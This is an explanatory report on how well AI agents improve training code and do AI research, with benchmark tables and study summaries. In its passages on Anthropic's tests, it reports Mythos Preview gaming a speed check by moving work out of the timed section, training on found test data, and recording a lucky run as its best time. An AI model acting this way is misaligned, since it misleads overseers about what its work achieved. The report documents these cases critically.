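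The team tested three open-weight language models on DiscoBench, a fixed set of tasks. The agents started with empty files for the parts they had to write. Ratings work as in chess, and the baseline is ordinary human-written code.

| | Valid solutions | Rating, datasets the agent could use | Rating, hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written baseline | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 66% | 1031 | 998 |
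| Devstral2 | 52% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52% | 892 | 931 |

No agent consistently beat the baseline, although the baselines are often not the best methods for their datasets. On hidden data, the baseline scored 146 points above DeepSeek-v3.2, so it should win about 70% of their comparisons. The baseline's lead over two of the three agents was larger on hidden datasets than on visible ones, a mild sign of the meta-overfitting that affected the search for Lion. Some programs failed outright because the agent had hard-coded the visible datasets' dimensions.

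In a smaller test with DeepSeek-v3.2, the share of valid solutions rose from 75% to 92% when agents started from working code, but many of the results stayed close to that code. Goldie and colleagues chose open models partly to save money, so stronger commercial models might do better.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Agents have improved fastest on tasks scored by running time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The middle two figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

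| Model | Average speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 52 times |

A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times, according to Anthropic.

The task fixes the goal, the way of measuring it and the checks. Claude gets no credit for a better model, and the checks are there to stop it from sacrificing correctness for speed, so a valid solution should be a computational speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't carry over to real training. By comparison, AlphaEvolve achieved its 23% speedup on a Gemini kernel that experts had already tuned. The trend in Claude's results is more useful than the size of the speedup because the task hasn't changed, so the trend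 shows how quickly Claude has improved at this kind of work.

A model can also raise this kind of score by cheating. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, leaving almost nothing to time. Anthropic removed these attempts from the results. On a forecasting task in the same set of tests, the model found the test data and trained on it.

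### Agents that choose their own experiments

Anthropic has also had agents study whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem that concerns learning more directly. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70 has recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. Teams of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

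This is probably the clearest published case of language-model agents finding a better way to train a language model. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents worked many more hours than the researchers. Anthropic also says the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it releases.

Agents make much less progress when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tables of data expects. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for its running costs, plus GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

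The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after weak experiments on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, and both finished with more than half of their money unspent. When automatic reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

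The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Two questions are also a very small sample, and neither called for a new learning rule. Still, the papers were not close to acceptance, and the agents never recommended accepting them in their own reviews. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

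Released models provide little evidence that agents have found new training methods. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the final training stages of a smaller model, Luna, and said this saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention that contribution, and saving researchers time doesn't show that Sol found a new method. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify behind the model's improvement to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, but it doesn't disclose the details.

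Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than the staff thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. An agent may have found a new training method that a company is keeping secret, though companies also have reasons to advertise such a success.

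### Why searches favour cheap scores

Searches favour scores that are quick to compute because they need so many. Marfinetz's search took 13 hours on one chip for up to 15,000 training runs, or about three seconds each. One of Sygkounas and colleagues' searches used about 1,200 GPU-hours. Ignoring differences between chips, that is enough for more than a million three-second runs, but only six runs that each take eight GPUs for a day. Six attempts are too few to guide a search, so searches for learning rules rely on proxy tasks, while a search for a faster kernel can measure speed on the real task.

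Short runs also favor rules that learn quickly at first. A 500-step test would rank a rule that starts fast and breaks down after 5,000 steps above one that starts slowly and wins after 10,000. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training language models, warns that promising results from small experiments sometimes don't carry over to large runs.

Random error also makes the winner of a search look better than it is. Suppose a search tests 2,500 equally good candidates, as many as Marfinetz's 50 generations of 50, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The highest score will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, which overstates the winner's quality by about 1.7 points. Retesting the winner with new random seeds, as Marfinetz did, removes this bias. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview exploiting the same effect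 deliberately. After optimising a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although the typical time was about 7.58.

Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because big ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, agents that are good at improving a score could speed up AI development without inventing a learning rule. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the work on leading models is open-ended research and how much is improvement on a fixed measure. They also list a case that supports Anthropic's view: agents reportedly beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. That contest scores both speed and quality and allows changes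 to the training settings, so it tests training efficiency, though on a very small model.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models judge which experiment to run, a skill that a fixed score doesn't capture. For 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, it had Claude models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.
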